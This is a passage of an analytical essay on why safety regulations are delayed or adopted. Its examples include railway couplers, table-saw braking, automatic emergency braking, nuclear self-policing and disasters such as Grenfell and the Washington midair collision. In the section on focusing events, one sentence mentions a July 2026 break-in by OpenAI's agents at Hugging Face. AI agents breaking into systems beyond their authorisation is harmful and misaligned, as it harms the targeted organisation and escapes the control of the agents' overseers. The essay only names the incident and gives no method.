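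These data are good evidence about ordinary federal rules, but most of those rules are routine, and many never trigger the heavier requirements. The average across all of them can be short even when a few expensive safety rules take decades. Time spent before a proposal is also hard to capture in a study of how proposals age. For OSHA's significant standards, that period was 54 of the 93 months, and for silica it was 39 of the 42 years between NIOSH's recommendation and the final rule. The apparent benefit of procedure could even arise because agencies facing more requirements do more of the work before they propose anything. Rules that agencies never attempt because the process looks hopeless don't appear in the data at all.

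Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Yackees' study contradicted the ossification thesis, and criticised their choice of data and period. He proposed asking experts on each agency's work how long is too long, and many of them consider ossification a serious problem. Their answers would add knowledge missing from the statistics, but many of these experts, like Silverstein, have spent years trying to get particular rules issued.

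GAO's figures partly support both sides. Silverstein noted that OSHA completed its early standards on asbestos, lead and cotton dust within one to four years, before most of the extra requirements existed. But the average time to complete a standard fell from 118 months in the 1990s to 91 in the 2000s, even though Congress had added the small-business panels in 1996 and new rules on the quality of agencies' data in 2000. Output fell more sharply, from 23 significant standards in the 1990s to ten in the 2000s. McGarity's argument would explain this drop, but so would a change to an administration that wants fewer rules.

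## Industry opposition, voluntary adoption and the change of sides

Firms that would have to pay for a rule can object at most steps in rulemaking, and they usually do. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a cost falls on a few firms, each has enough at stake to hire lawyers and send experts to hearings. Millions of people who share a benefit each have too little at stake to fight for it, and they get it even if they do nothing.

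Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when the driver fails to. NHTSA estimated that its 2024 AEB rule would cost $354 million a year and bring net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The benefits come to roughly $17 to $21 for each of about 340 million Americans, while the cost, split evenly among 20 carmakers, is nearly $18 million each per year unless they can pass it on to buyers.

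James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), called this pattern "entrepreneurial politics". Such laws pass when a campaigner or politician makes the public care about the problem, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s. Insurers can also speak for the scattered beneficiaries, because they pay for many of the accidents and so have the large stake that individual victims lack. The insurer State Farm, for example, challenged the airbag repeal in court.

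### Air brakes and automatic couplers

Some firms hold back because a safety practice is not profitable until other firms adopt it too. In the 1860s, brakemen on American freight trains walked along the roofs to turn a handbrake on each car. To join two cars, a worker stood between them and guided an iron link into place as the cars met. Many workers lost fingers or hands, or were killed. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented an air brake that let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive, and in 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked automatically on contact.

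Railroads soon fitted air brakes to passenger trains, but most freight cars went without them for about 20 years. A railroad's passenger cars mostly ran in its own trains, but its freight cars travelled all over the country in other companies' trains, where a single car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every car behind it.

Couplers had a similar problem, because a coupling was automatic only if both cars had compatible equipment. If a share *q* of cars have the new coupler and trains mix cars at random, a share *q*² of couplings are automatic. That is only 1 percent of couplings when 10 percent of cars are equipped, and 25 percent when half are.

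Suppose a coupler costs *c* and would be worth *g* to the railroad if every other car had one. Its value today is then *gq*, and buying it pays only if

*q* > *c*/*g*.

If the coupler costs 40 percent of what it would be worth once every car had one, no railroad has a reason to start until 40 percent of cars already have it, though all would gain from a complete changeover. The real threshold was probably higher, because much of the benefit went to workers. The law of the time made it hard for injured workers to win damages, so the railroads bore little of the cost of injuries from the old equipment.

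In 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, the industry's technical body, adopted Janney's type of coupler as its standard. Railroads then knew which design to buy but had no common deadline for buying it. Several states passed their own coupler laws in the 1880s, and in 1889 President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for a national law.

The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic, and enough air-braked cars in each train for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen. A railroad that had equipped its own cars could also refuse other companies' cars that lacked compatible brakes. A company that fell behind could therefore lose business, which reversed the earlier incentive to wait.

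The Act set a deadline of January 1898, which the Interstate Commerce Commission extended to August 1900. By the commission's count, coupling accidents killed 433 railroad workers and injured 11,277 in the year to June 1893. By 1902 the yearly figures were below 200 deaths and 3,000 injuries, although the workforce had grown by more than a third. Some of that improvement would have come without the Act, since railroads were already converting their fleets.

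The delay was under 11 years from Harrison's request, compared with at least 34 for positive train control. Congress acted when the equipment was mature and the industry had agreed on a design. Coupling injuries also happened every day, so nobody had to estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

### The saw that stops on contact with skin

A table saw works the same whatever saws other people own, so a coordination problem cannot explain why most table saws lack a well-known safety device. The device runs a small electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a spring drives an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The device dates from 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, offered it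 to the large manufacturers, but none put it into production. In April 2003 he and his colleagues petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such a system on all table saws. Their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws soon afterwards.

The commission did not formally start a rulemaking until October 2011, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In May 2017 it proposed that a saw must cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second. The probe travels that far in 3.5 thousandths of a second, too fast for a person or an ordinary brake to stop the blade. The commission published a revised proposal in November 2023.

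The National Consumers League, a campaign group, estimates that table saws cause 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, and that these injuries cost society more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. That is about $73,000 per injury. Injured people, their employers and their health insurers pay most of this, and manufacturers pay little. Opponents can fairly reply that hobbyists worried about the danger are free to buy a SawStop saw, but employees and students usually have to use the saw they are given.

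The most serious objection concerned patents. The CPSC now argues that the rule would have required "a single patented active-injury-mitigation technology" and given a foreign company a near-monopoly. SawStop has had a German owner since 2017. The worry had some basis, because when Bosch launched a saw that dropped the blade below the table, SawStop used its patents to block imports of it. In 2024 SawStop promised to open a key patent to everyone if the rule took effect, though it held many others. But American patents generally last 20 years from filing, so they justify postponing such a rule more than abandoning it, and more than 20 years had already passed since the petition.

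The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also advised against the rule. In August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would drop the rule, and its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The CPSC formally withdrew the rule on 29 September. A future commission would have to start again with a new proposal.

SawStop's role was unusual because firms rarely petition for a costly requirement on their own product. Opponents could use its financial interest to present the rule as a favour to one company, though that interest is not evidence against the device.

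### Liability, insurance and ratings

A practice can also spread because firms fear being sued. In March 1928 two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio, which would have picked up the storm warnings. The owners answered that few tug companies supplied radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". British regulators usually start from what competent firms already do, but under Hand's principle a court can find a firm negligent for omitting a precaution that most of its competitors also omit.

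Liability has done less to make table saws safer. A jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer who was badly injured on a saw without skin detection, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2011. Most manufacturers kept selling saws without skin detection. A court orders payment to one victim at a time, and the next jury may decide differently, so a manufacturer can treat an occasional loss as a cost of doing business.

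Insurers can turn the risk of such losses into a regular premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways they have reduced accidents: inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, refusing cover to those who ignore safety codes, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers have sometimes made matters worse by underpricing risks to win customers, or by encouraging firms to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm in catastrophic accidents that do not involve a firm's product, because market pressure on safety is weakest there.

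NHTSA tests new cars and gives them safety ratings of up to five stars, and carmakers often fit equipment that no law requires because a good rating helps attract buyers. But the agency controls what the stars measure, so the industry has reason to lobby over ratings too. In 2024 NHTSA said it would add pedestrian braking and several other features to the programme. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the agency then delayed the change by a year, to model year 2027, after a carmakers' group complained that NHTSA had failed to publish the pedestrian crash test procedures.

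### Why self-policing worked in nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but badly damaged public trust in nuclear power. By the end of the year the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. INPO usually inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. It keeps the reports from the public but discusses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where those whose plants got poor grades have to face their peers.

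Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one company could close every company's reactors. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how the others behaved. INPO had few enough members for all of them to know one another. Most were also local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by sharing safety methods. The industry's mutual insurer added financial pressure by making INPO membership a condition of cover.

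Even so, INPO needed the support of the government regulator, the NRC. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Emergency reactor shutdowns fell steeply across the industry after 1980, but the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO alone.

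The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had a similar origin but weaker controls. American chemical companies adopted it after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, at first without outside inspections or meaningful penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that companies in the programme cut their pollution more slowly than comparable firms outside it. Firms with poor records could join to improve their reputation without changing much.

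### From forcing technology to following the market

Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* describes how Congress created NHTSA's car safety programme in 1966 to make carmakers adopt safety technology they had no plans to develop. Carmakers fought the early standards, and the agency suffered damaging defeats in court. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing rules and relied on recalls of defective cars, which courts and politicians readily supported.

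NHTSA returned to rulemaking around 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it to. But its new rules mainly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. The agency let the industry develop a device, then wrote a performance standard for it and required it on the remaining cars. Firms had little reason to sue over rules they already largely met.

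Mashaw and Harfst regard this as a sensible adaptation by an agency that courts and politicians had repeatedly punished for doing more. But they think that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to avoidable deaths, and they cite airbags as an example. The rules also achieved less than it seems, because much of the equipment would have spread without them, as most rear-view cameras probably would have.

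Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a good test of their account because NHTSA tried both approaches on it. On 17 March 2016, NHTSA announced a pledge that it had negotiated jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Twenty carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make AEB standard on nearly all cars by September 2022 and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025 (IIHS 2016). Congress ordered a binding standard in November 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024.

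| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most new cars | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by at least 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| If a car falls short | No legal penalty | The carmaker may not sell it |

The pledge fits Mashaw and Harfst's pattern, and the industry kept it. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 companies had equipped nearly all their light vehicles with automatic emergency braking.

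The 2024 rule broke with the pattern. Nearly every new car had the device by then, but the rule required performance that many existing systems could not deliver. The carmakers' association asked NHTSA to reconsider, called the largely unchanged rule "disastrous", and sued in January 2025. The new administration then had the case paused while it reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

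On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. The agency is still taking comments, and the 2029 date stands until it issues a final rule, although its press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Early tests of 2025 models found that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, NHTSA also fears that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so could not sell them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, whose board includes insurers, called the extension "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

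Carmakers' opposition therefore depended on how well the brakes had to work. Companies that had voluntarily put automatic emergency braking (AEB) on almost every car still went to court over a standard that would have forced them to improve it.

### Whether the pledge shortened the wait

Three consumer groups had petitioned NHTSA for a braking mandate in January 2016, two months before the pledge. The Center for Auto Safety (2016), one of the three, accused the agency of negotiating "behind closed doors" to avoid a rule. But NHTSA published minutes of the meetings and met the other two petitioners that January. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, criticized the long lead time instead. She said in PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* that it was "all about the auto companies saving money", because it spared them from redesigning cars early.

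In January 2017 NHTSA refused the petition. It argued that the pledge and the ratings would bring much the same benefits as a rule, and would make the basic equipment standard up to three years sooner than a rule would. The petitioners had objected that neither was enforceable and that the pledge set weaker tests than the ratings. NHTSA answered that it could begin a rulemaking later if necessary.

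The agency's estimate of the time saved is plausible but may be somewhat high. The later rule's 2029 deadline falls almost eight years after Congress ordered the rule. A rulemaking that began in January 2016 and took as long would have bound carmakers from late 2023, about a year after the pledge's main deadline.

Heavy trucks suggest that the alternative could have been much slower. In October 2015, NHTSA granted a petition to start a rulemaking on automatic braking for them. Eleven years later there is still no final rule, and truckers complain that the brakes mistakenly respond to shadows or guardrails. The comparison is imperfect because trucks are harder to equip than cars, but it shows that granting a petition doesn't guarantee a timely rule.

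The pledge probably postponed a stricter standard. Almost five years passed between the refusal and Congress's order, and in that time the insurers' institute found that pedestrian braking systems performed poorly in the dark. It asked NHTSA to require better ones, according to Carrier Management (2024), and its president, David Harkey, later criticised the 2029 deadline as too far away. But NHTSA also refused the petition because it wanted its staff for other rules, so it might have done so even without the pledge.

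The pledge most likely brought forward the basic device and delayed the better one. The delay might have been shorter if the parties had agreed in advance on what would trigger a rule, such as poor results in tests with pedestrians. As it was, carmakers could meet every term of the pledge with systems that still failed to protect people walking at night.

### Why firms change sides

A firm that has already paid for a safety practice may want the law to require it, because the mandate would raise the costs of rivals that have not yet adopted it. A firm that sells the product a mandate would require, such as SawStop, has even more to gain. The same motive helps explain why DuPont came to support limits on ozone-depleting chemicals once it expected to sell substitutes.

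One national rule can look cheaper to firms than many different state laws. In the 1980s American household appliance manufacturers faced a growing number of state energy standards. They negotiated a national standard with environmental campaigners, and Congress enacted it in 1987. The manufacturers supported it because it generally replaced the state standards. A federal rule can also protect firms from lawsuits. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that an injured driver could not sue Honda for not fitting an airbag, because the 1984 airbag rule had let manufacturers choose which devices to fit.

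Competition can also lead a firm that is willing to adopt a safety device to support a mandate. If a safer saw costs more and buyers mostly compare prices, a manufacturer that adds the device loses sales to those that don't. Requiring it of every manufacturer removes that disadvantage. A mandate may also drive out small competitors that cannot spread the cost over many sales. That is a less public-spirited reason to support one, and large AI companies that ask for regulation may have the same motive.

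Firms that change sides usually back a particular version of the rule, often one they already meet or one that overrides stricter state laws. John Bozzella, who leads the carmakers' association, welcomed NHTSA's November 2026 proposal but said the braking standard still needed "substantial" changes. He warned that carmakers might stop selling some models if those changes weren't made.

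## Accidents as triggers: when they move lawmakers and when they do not

A disaster can overcome opposition that has blocked a requirement for years, as the Chatsworth collision did with train control. But most accidents do not lead to new laws. Since 2008 the NTSB has investigated 211 cases in which aircraft collided or came too close to each other, killing 281 people in total, according to Homendy (2026), in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*. The current bills to require ADS-B In followed only one of these cases, the Washington collision of January 2025, which killed 67 of the 281.

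### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained this pattern with the idea of a policy window. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews he held over four years with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop largely independently. A window opens when an accident, an election or some other change lets an advocate bring all three together. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when their attention moves elsewhere, or when nobody has a workable proposal. If Kingdon is right, laws passed after accidents should mostly contain measures that somebody drafted beforehand.

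Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, concentrated in one place or group, and known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. An event can qualify without killing anyone. Three Mile Island does, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 probably does too.

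Birkland compared news coverage and congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, an organised group of scientists and engineers pressed Congress for better preparation. Hurricanes also did great damage but had no comparable group, and Congress talked mostly about relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of about 14 years in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland therefore expects an accident to matter most when it does visible harm and organised advocates are ready to use it.

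Birkland's account is easier to test than Kingdon's because researchers can count hearings and news stories. But these counts measure attention, and Congress can hold many hearings without passing a law. Kingdon's policy windows are easiest to recognise after a law has passed. If a bill fails, a defender of the theory can always say that the window never opened.

### The drug law of 1938

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the flavour and appearance but not the safety, which the law did not require it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a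 "solution".

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin ask how much of the Act the deaths explain, since a bill already existed. FDA officials had helped draft it in 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, kept reintroducing revised versions. The bill nearly passed in 1936 but failed in a dispute over which agency should police drug advertising. The Senate passed it again in March 1937, six months before the first deaths.

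The deaths revived a bill that was stuck in the House and changed its contents. Earlier versions did not require manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and Congress added that requirement only after the poisonings. The prepared bill therefore better explains the Act's rules on cosmetics, factory inspections and false claims of a cure. But the safety requirement, which moved the burden of proof to manufacturers and turned out to be the most important part of the Act, is better explained by the deaths. This fits poorly with Kingdon's prediction, although the new clause was short and Congress could attach it to a finished text. Congress had also settled the dispute over advertising in March 1938 with a separate law, which had little to do with sulfanilamide.

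### Steamboat boilers, 1816 to 1852

Boilers on American steamboats began exploding in 1816, but Congress passed no law on them for 22 years. Many people believed the explosions had mysterious causes, such as water turning into hydrogen, and some doubted that the federal government had any right to regulate private boats.

John Burke describes the search for the cause of boiler explosions in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia for the practical sciences, formed a committee to study the explosions, and the Treasury paid for its experiments. The committee built a small boiler with glass windows to watch the water inside. It found no support for the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. It also burst metal cylinders by raising the pressure slowly, which disproved the common belief that a gradual increase would tear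 a boiler open harmlessly. In 1836 the committee published its results with a draft law.

On 25 April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Ten weeks later Congress passed an act requiring boiler inspections every six months. But the act did not define a sound boiler or specify what an inspector had to know, and boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars for each inspection. Its strongest clause applied only in court, where a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise.

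Steamboat explosions continued, and by 1848 the Commissioner of Patents had counted 233 since 1816, with about 2,560 deaths. After several more disasters, Congress passed a much stronger act in August 1852. It set up a federal inspection service, required a pressure test at one and a half times the working pressure, and required engineers and pilots on passenger steamers to have a licence. It exempted freight boats, tugs and ferries. Deaths from explosions on passenger steamers fell steeply in the following years.

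Congress had known of the main technical remedies since 1836. By 1852 it also had 14 years of evidence that the weak 1838 act did not work, which made the old objections about private property harder to defend. That act may even have delayed the stronger one by letting Congress say it had dealt with the problem.

### The *Titanic* and the lifeboat scale

The *Titanic* carried more lifeboats than the law required when it sank in April 1912. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, on a scale dating from 1894 that stopped at 10,000 tons. A ship of that size or larger needed 16 boats under its davits, the cranes that lower them. The *Titanic* measured about 46,000 tons and carried 20 boats, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard. About 1,500 died.

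The Board of Trade knew that ships had outgrown its lifeboat scale. In 1911 an advisory committee recommended a modest extension, but the Board had not adopted it when the Titanic sailed. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser until 1911, told the British inquiry that he had seen no need for more boats because large liners were well built, followed agreed routes and carried radio. Few passengers had died on the Atlantic in the preceding years, which supported his view, but a few safe years are weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in several decades.

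Shipping companies added lifeboats within weeks of the Titanic's sinking, and Britain changed its rules. In January 1914, 21 months after the sinking, 13 countries signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required lifeboat places for everyone aboard. It also called for drills, a continuous radio watch on large passenger ships, and an ice patrol. The First World War prevented the convention from taking effect as planned, though several countries put parts of it into their own laws.

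More lifeboats were a cheap and available remedy, and the *Titanic*'s own davits could have handled them, but the shortage was only part of the problem. About 700 people left in boats that could have held 1,178, and the crew was still trying to launch the last two as the ship went down. Drills, and a radio watch on nearby ships, might have saved as many people as extra boats. Extra boats could also do harm. George Hilton argues in *Eastland* (1995) that lifeboats and rafts added after the *Titanic* disaster made the *Eastland*, an already unstable excursion ship, more top-heavy. It capsized at its dock in Chicago in 1915, killing 844 people.

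### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

On 3 July 2009 a fire in Lakanal House, a 14-storey block of council flats in south London, killed three women and three children. The fire spread up and down the outside of the building through panels under the windows. When the inquests ended almost four years later, in March 2013, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, asked the government to make its fire safety guidance clearer, particularly on fire spreading over external walls, and to encourage landlords to install sprinklers in high-rise housing.

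Eric Pickles, the minister responsible, replied in May 2013 that his department expected to publish new guidance in 2016–17. A group of members of Parliament repeatedly wrote to ministers to press for it. The department had still not published it by 14 June 2017, when a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower in west London spread to the outside of the building and up its new cladding. The fire killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

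The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that officials had received warnings about this kind of cladding for years. A large-scale test done for the government in 2001 had shown how dangerously such panels could burn, but the department neither published the result nor tightened the rules. The inquiry also blamed the government's campaign to reduce regulation, which made officials reluctant to propose new requirements even where lives were at stake. After the Lakanal House fire, there was therefore opposition to new rules within the department that had the power to make them.

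After Grenfell, the same department moved faster. From December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall, and in 2022 Parliament created a building safety regulator. Removing dangerous cladding from existing blocks took much longer because owners, developers and the government disagreed about who should pay.

Acting on the coroner's letter might not have prevented the second fire. She asked for clearer guidance and more sprinklers, but not for a ban on the type of panel later used at Grenfell. Still, clearer guidance would have made it harder to argue that such panels were acceptable, and the tower's refurbishment did not finish until 2016, three years after her letter.

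### How ADS-B In waited for an accident

The NTSB has been concerned about midair collisions for as long as it has been concerned about trains. In 1969 an airliner and a small private plane collided near Shelbyville, Indiana, killing 83 people. Homendy told senators that the NTSB then asked for a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft, and that the FAA introduced one only after two decades and an order from Congress. That system, called TCAS, did not prevent the Washington collision.

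The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control* (2010) required aircraft to broadcast their positions from 2020 but did not require them to carry receivers, known as ADS-B In. It called a receiver requirement "premature" because nobody had substantiated the benefits of fitting every aircraft and technical standards were "still in their infancy". The FAA also dropped stricter broadcast standards that would have supported more uses of ADS-B In, after operators objected to the cost.

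Two years later Congress ordered a rule anyway. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's 2012 funding bill would make the agency begin a rulemaking within a year to require ADS-B In by 2020 in congested airspace or at congested airports. Congress set this statutory deadline during the 17 years between the NTSB's recommendation and the ROTOR Act, but it produced no requirement.

The law gave the FAA until 14 February 2013 to start a rulemaking on ADS-B In, but any requirement depended on a check that the equipment and ground systems were ready. The FAA asked an industry committee how to design a mandate whose benefits would exceed its costs before 2035. In its report, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast In Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2012), the committee advised the FAA not to propose one. It saw no "compelling business case" and thought a 2020 deadline was unachievable. It estimated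 that once standards were ready, manufacturers would need at least two years to bring equipment to market, and major airlines about six more to install it. It also wanted any future rule to exempt military aircraft.

The committee and the NTSB were judging different benefits of ADS-B In. The committee looked at it largely as a way to fit more flights into crowded airspace, while the NTSB was recommending it mainly to prevent collisions. The committee's list of ten uses included one that warns pilots about nearby traffic, but it left that one out when it chose the five that would most help the business case.

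The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Implementation of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012* later reported that the FAA had not met the law's provisions for speeding up ADS-B. The law set a deadline for the agency but also included a readiness test that gave it a good reason to wait. For train control, Congress had instead set a date in 2008 by which the railroads themselves had to have a working system.

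### After the Washington collision

The accident gave the NTSB the evidence it had lacked. In a simulation, the NTSB found that ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew about a minute's warning. NTSB (2026) reported that the crew would have heard two alerts giving the helicopter's direction and distance, the second 35 seconds before the collision. According to Homendy, the helicopter crew would have had 48 seconds' warning, but they got none. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to adopt its earlier recommendations on ADS-B In among the contributing factors. It also cited too many arrivals at the airport and weak safety management in the Army.

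The Associated Press reported that the Army helicopter had also been flying without ADS-B Out because of security concerns, even though it was on a training flight. ADS-B relies on aircraft reporting their positions, so it works less well when some do not. Ground stations can relay radar positions for these aircraft, but the FAA warned in 2010 that this may give pilots less information than a direct broadcast. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to include military aircraft, but doing so gave the Pentagon a reason to resist.

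Senator Ted Cruz introduced the ROTOR Act in July 2025 (Fox 5 DC, *What is the ROTOR Act?*). It would have let the FAA accept cheap portable receivers in small aircraft, which answered part of the objection about cost (AVweb, *Senate Unanimously Passes ROTOR Act*). The Pentagon endorsed the bill in December but withdrew its support shortly before the House vote in February, citing "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks". The sponsors replied that the bill already made exceptions for certain classified flights.

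The House's alternative, the ALERT Act, began as a much weaker bill. In a side-by-side comparison, the NTSB pointed out that it required equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals but did not require that the equipment work or be switched on. In several kinds of airspace, it covered only turbine-powered aircraft. It also required the FAA to follow the recommendations of the committee that negotiated the rule.

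House committees revised the ALERT Act in March, and the transportation committee approved it by 62 to 0. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reported that the NTSB now accepted that the bill addressed its recommendations, but that the airline pilots' union still wanted a full ADS-B In system in commercial aircraft. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10. AIN's *U.S. House Overwhelmingly Approves Alert Act Mandating ADS-B Use* reported support from business and private aviation groups and a deadline of 31 December 2031.

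The victims' families objected that some of the technology in the ALERT Act was not ready to install. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that they predicted companies would ask for waivers and Congress would come under pressure to postpone the deadline, which is roughly what happened with train control. The families played the same role for this bill as the earthquake scientists in Birkland's study, keeping up the pressure through more than a year of negotiations between the two chambers.

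In October 2026 the Army published its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) said this added urgency to talks on an air safety bill. AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that the agreement Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell announced on 17 November covered only civilian aircraft, and that lawmakers did not yet have text for a bill.

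Meanwhile the Army was preparing to resume training flights near the airport. The FAA had suspended them in May 2025 after a Black Hawk came too close to two passenger jets, which had to abandon their landings, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*. The Army postponed the flights after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and an official said it hoped to restart them in January. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reported in early December that lawmakers had still not settled the military provisions.

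By then, 22 months after the collision, Congress had passed no law. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and Cruz said he aimed to pass the bill before that.

### How attention fades: Deepwater Horizon

Anthony Downs described the usual course of public concern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). People become alarmed about a problem and expect a quick solution. Then they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and they turn to another issue. When a rule takes years to write, the hardest decisions will come after most people have lost interest.

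On 20 April 2010 an exploratory oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The well had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed with steel blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The blades failed to seal it because the pipe had buckled and was off-centre.

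Regulators had some warning that the blades might fail. A 2004 study for the government found that only three of 14 new rigs had equipment shown to cut pipe at the pressure of the deepest water they would work in. But nobody had a detailed new standard ready to adopt.

The government acted quickly where it could. It suspended deepwater drilling for several months, issued interim safety rules in October 2010 and broke up the agency that had both regulated drilling and collected oil revenue. The House passed a broad reform bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The main rule on blowout preventers came in April 2016, six years after the accident. It required equipment that could centre the pipe while cutting it, checks by government-approved outside experts, and monitoring of wells from the shore.

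In 2019, under a new president, the regulator stopped approving the outside experts and loosened the monitoring requirements. It left about four-fifths of the 2016 provisions unchanged, by its own count. In 2023, under another president, it tightened parts of the rule again, including the requirement on what the equipment must be able to seal.

Some of the six years were needed because investigators had to recover the blowout preventer from the seabed and find out why it had failed. A standard written in the summer of 2010 might not have accounted for the buckled pipe. But by 2016 the industry had more influence over the details than it would have had while oil was still flowing. The accident's most lasting effect was probably to put the basic requirements into a formal rule, which later officials could change only through another rulemaking.

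### Which conditions matter

Five conditions might explain why some accidents lead to requirements and others do not: a clear cause, a ready remedy, identifiable victims, an institution able to act, and weak opposition. The table leaves out the condition about victims because people died in every case and the public could learn who they were.

| Accident | Clear cause | Ready remedy | Able institution | Weak opposition | Result |
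|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*, 1838 | Disputed | Yes, mostly unused | No | No | Weak law in 10 weeks |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Strong law in about 8 months |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Convention in 21 months |
| Lakanal House, 2009 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No new guidance by 2017 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Partly | No | Under reorganisation | No | Main rule in 6 years, later revised |
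| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for new blocks | Ban in 18 months |
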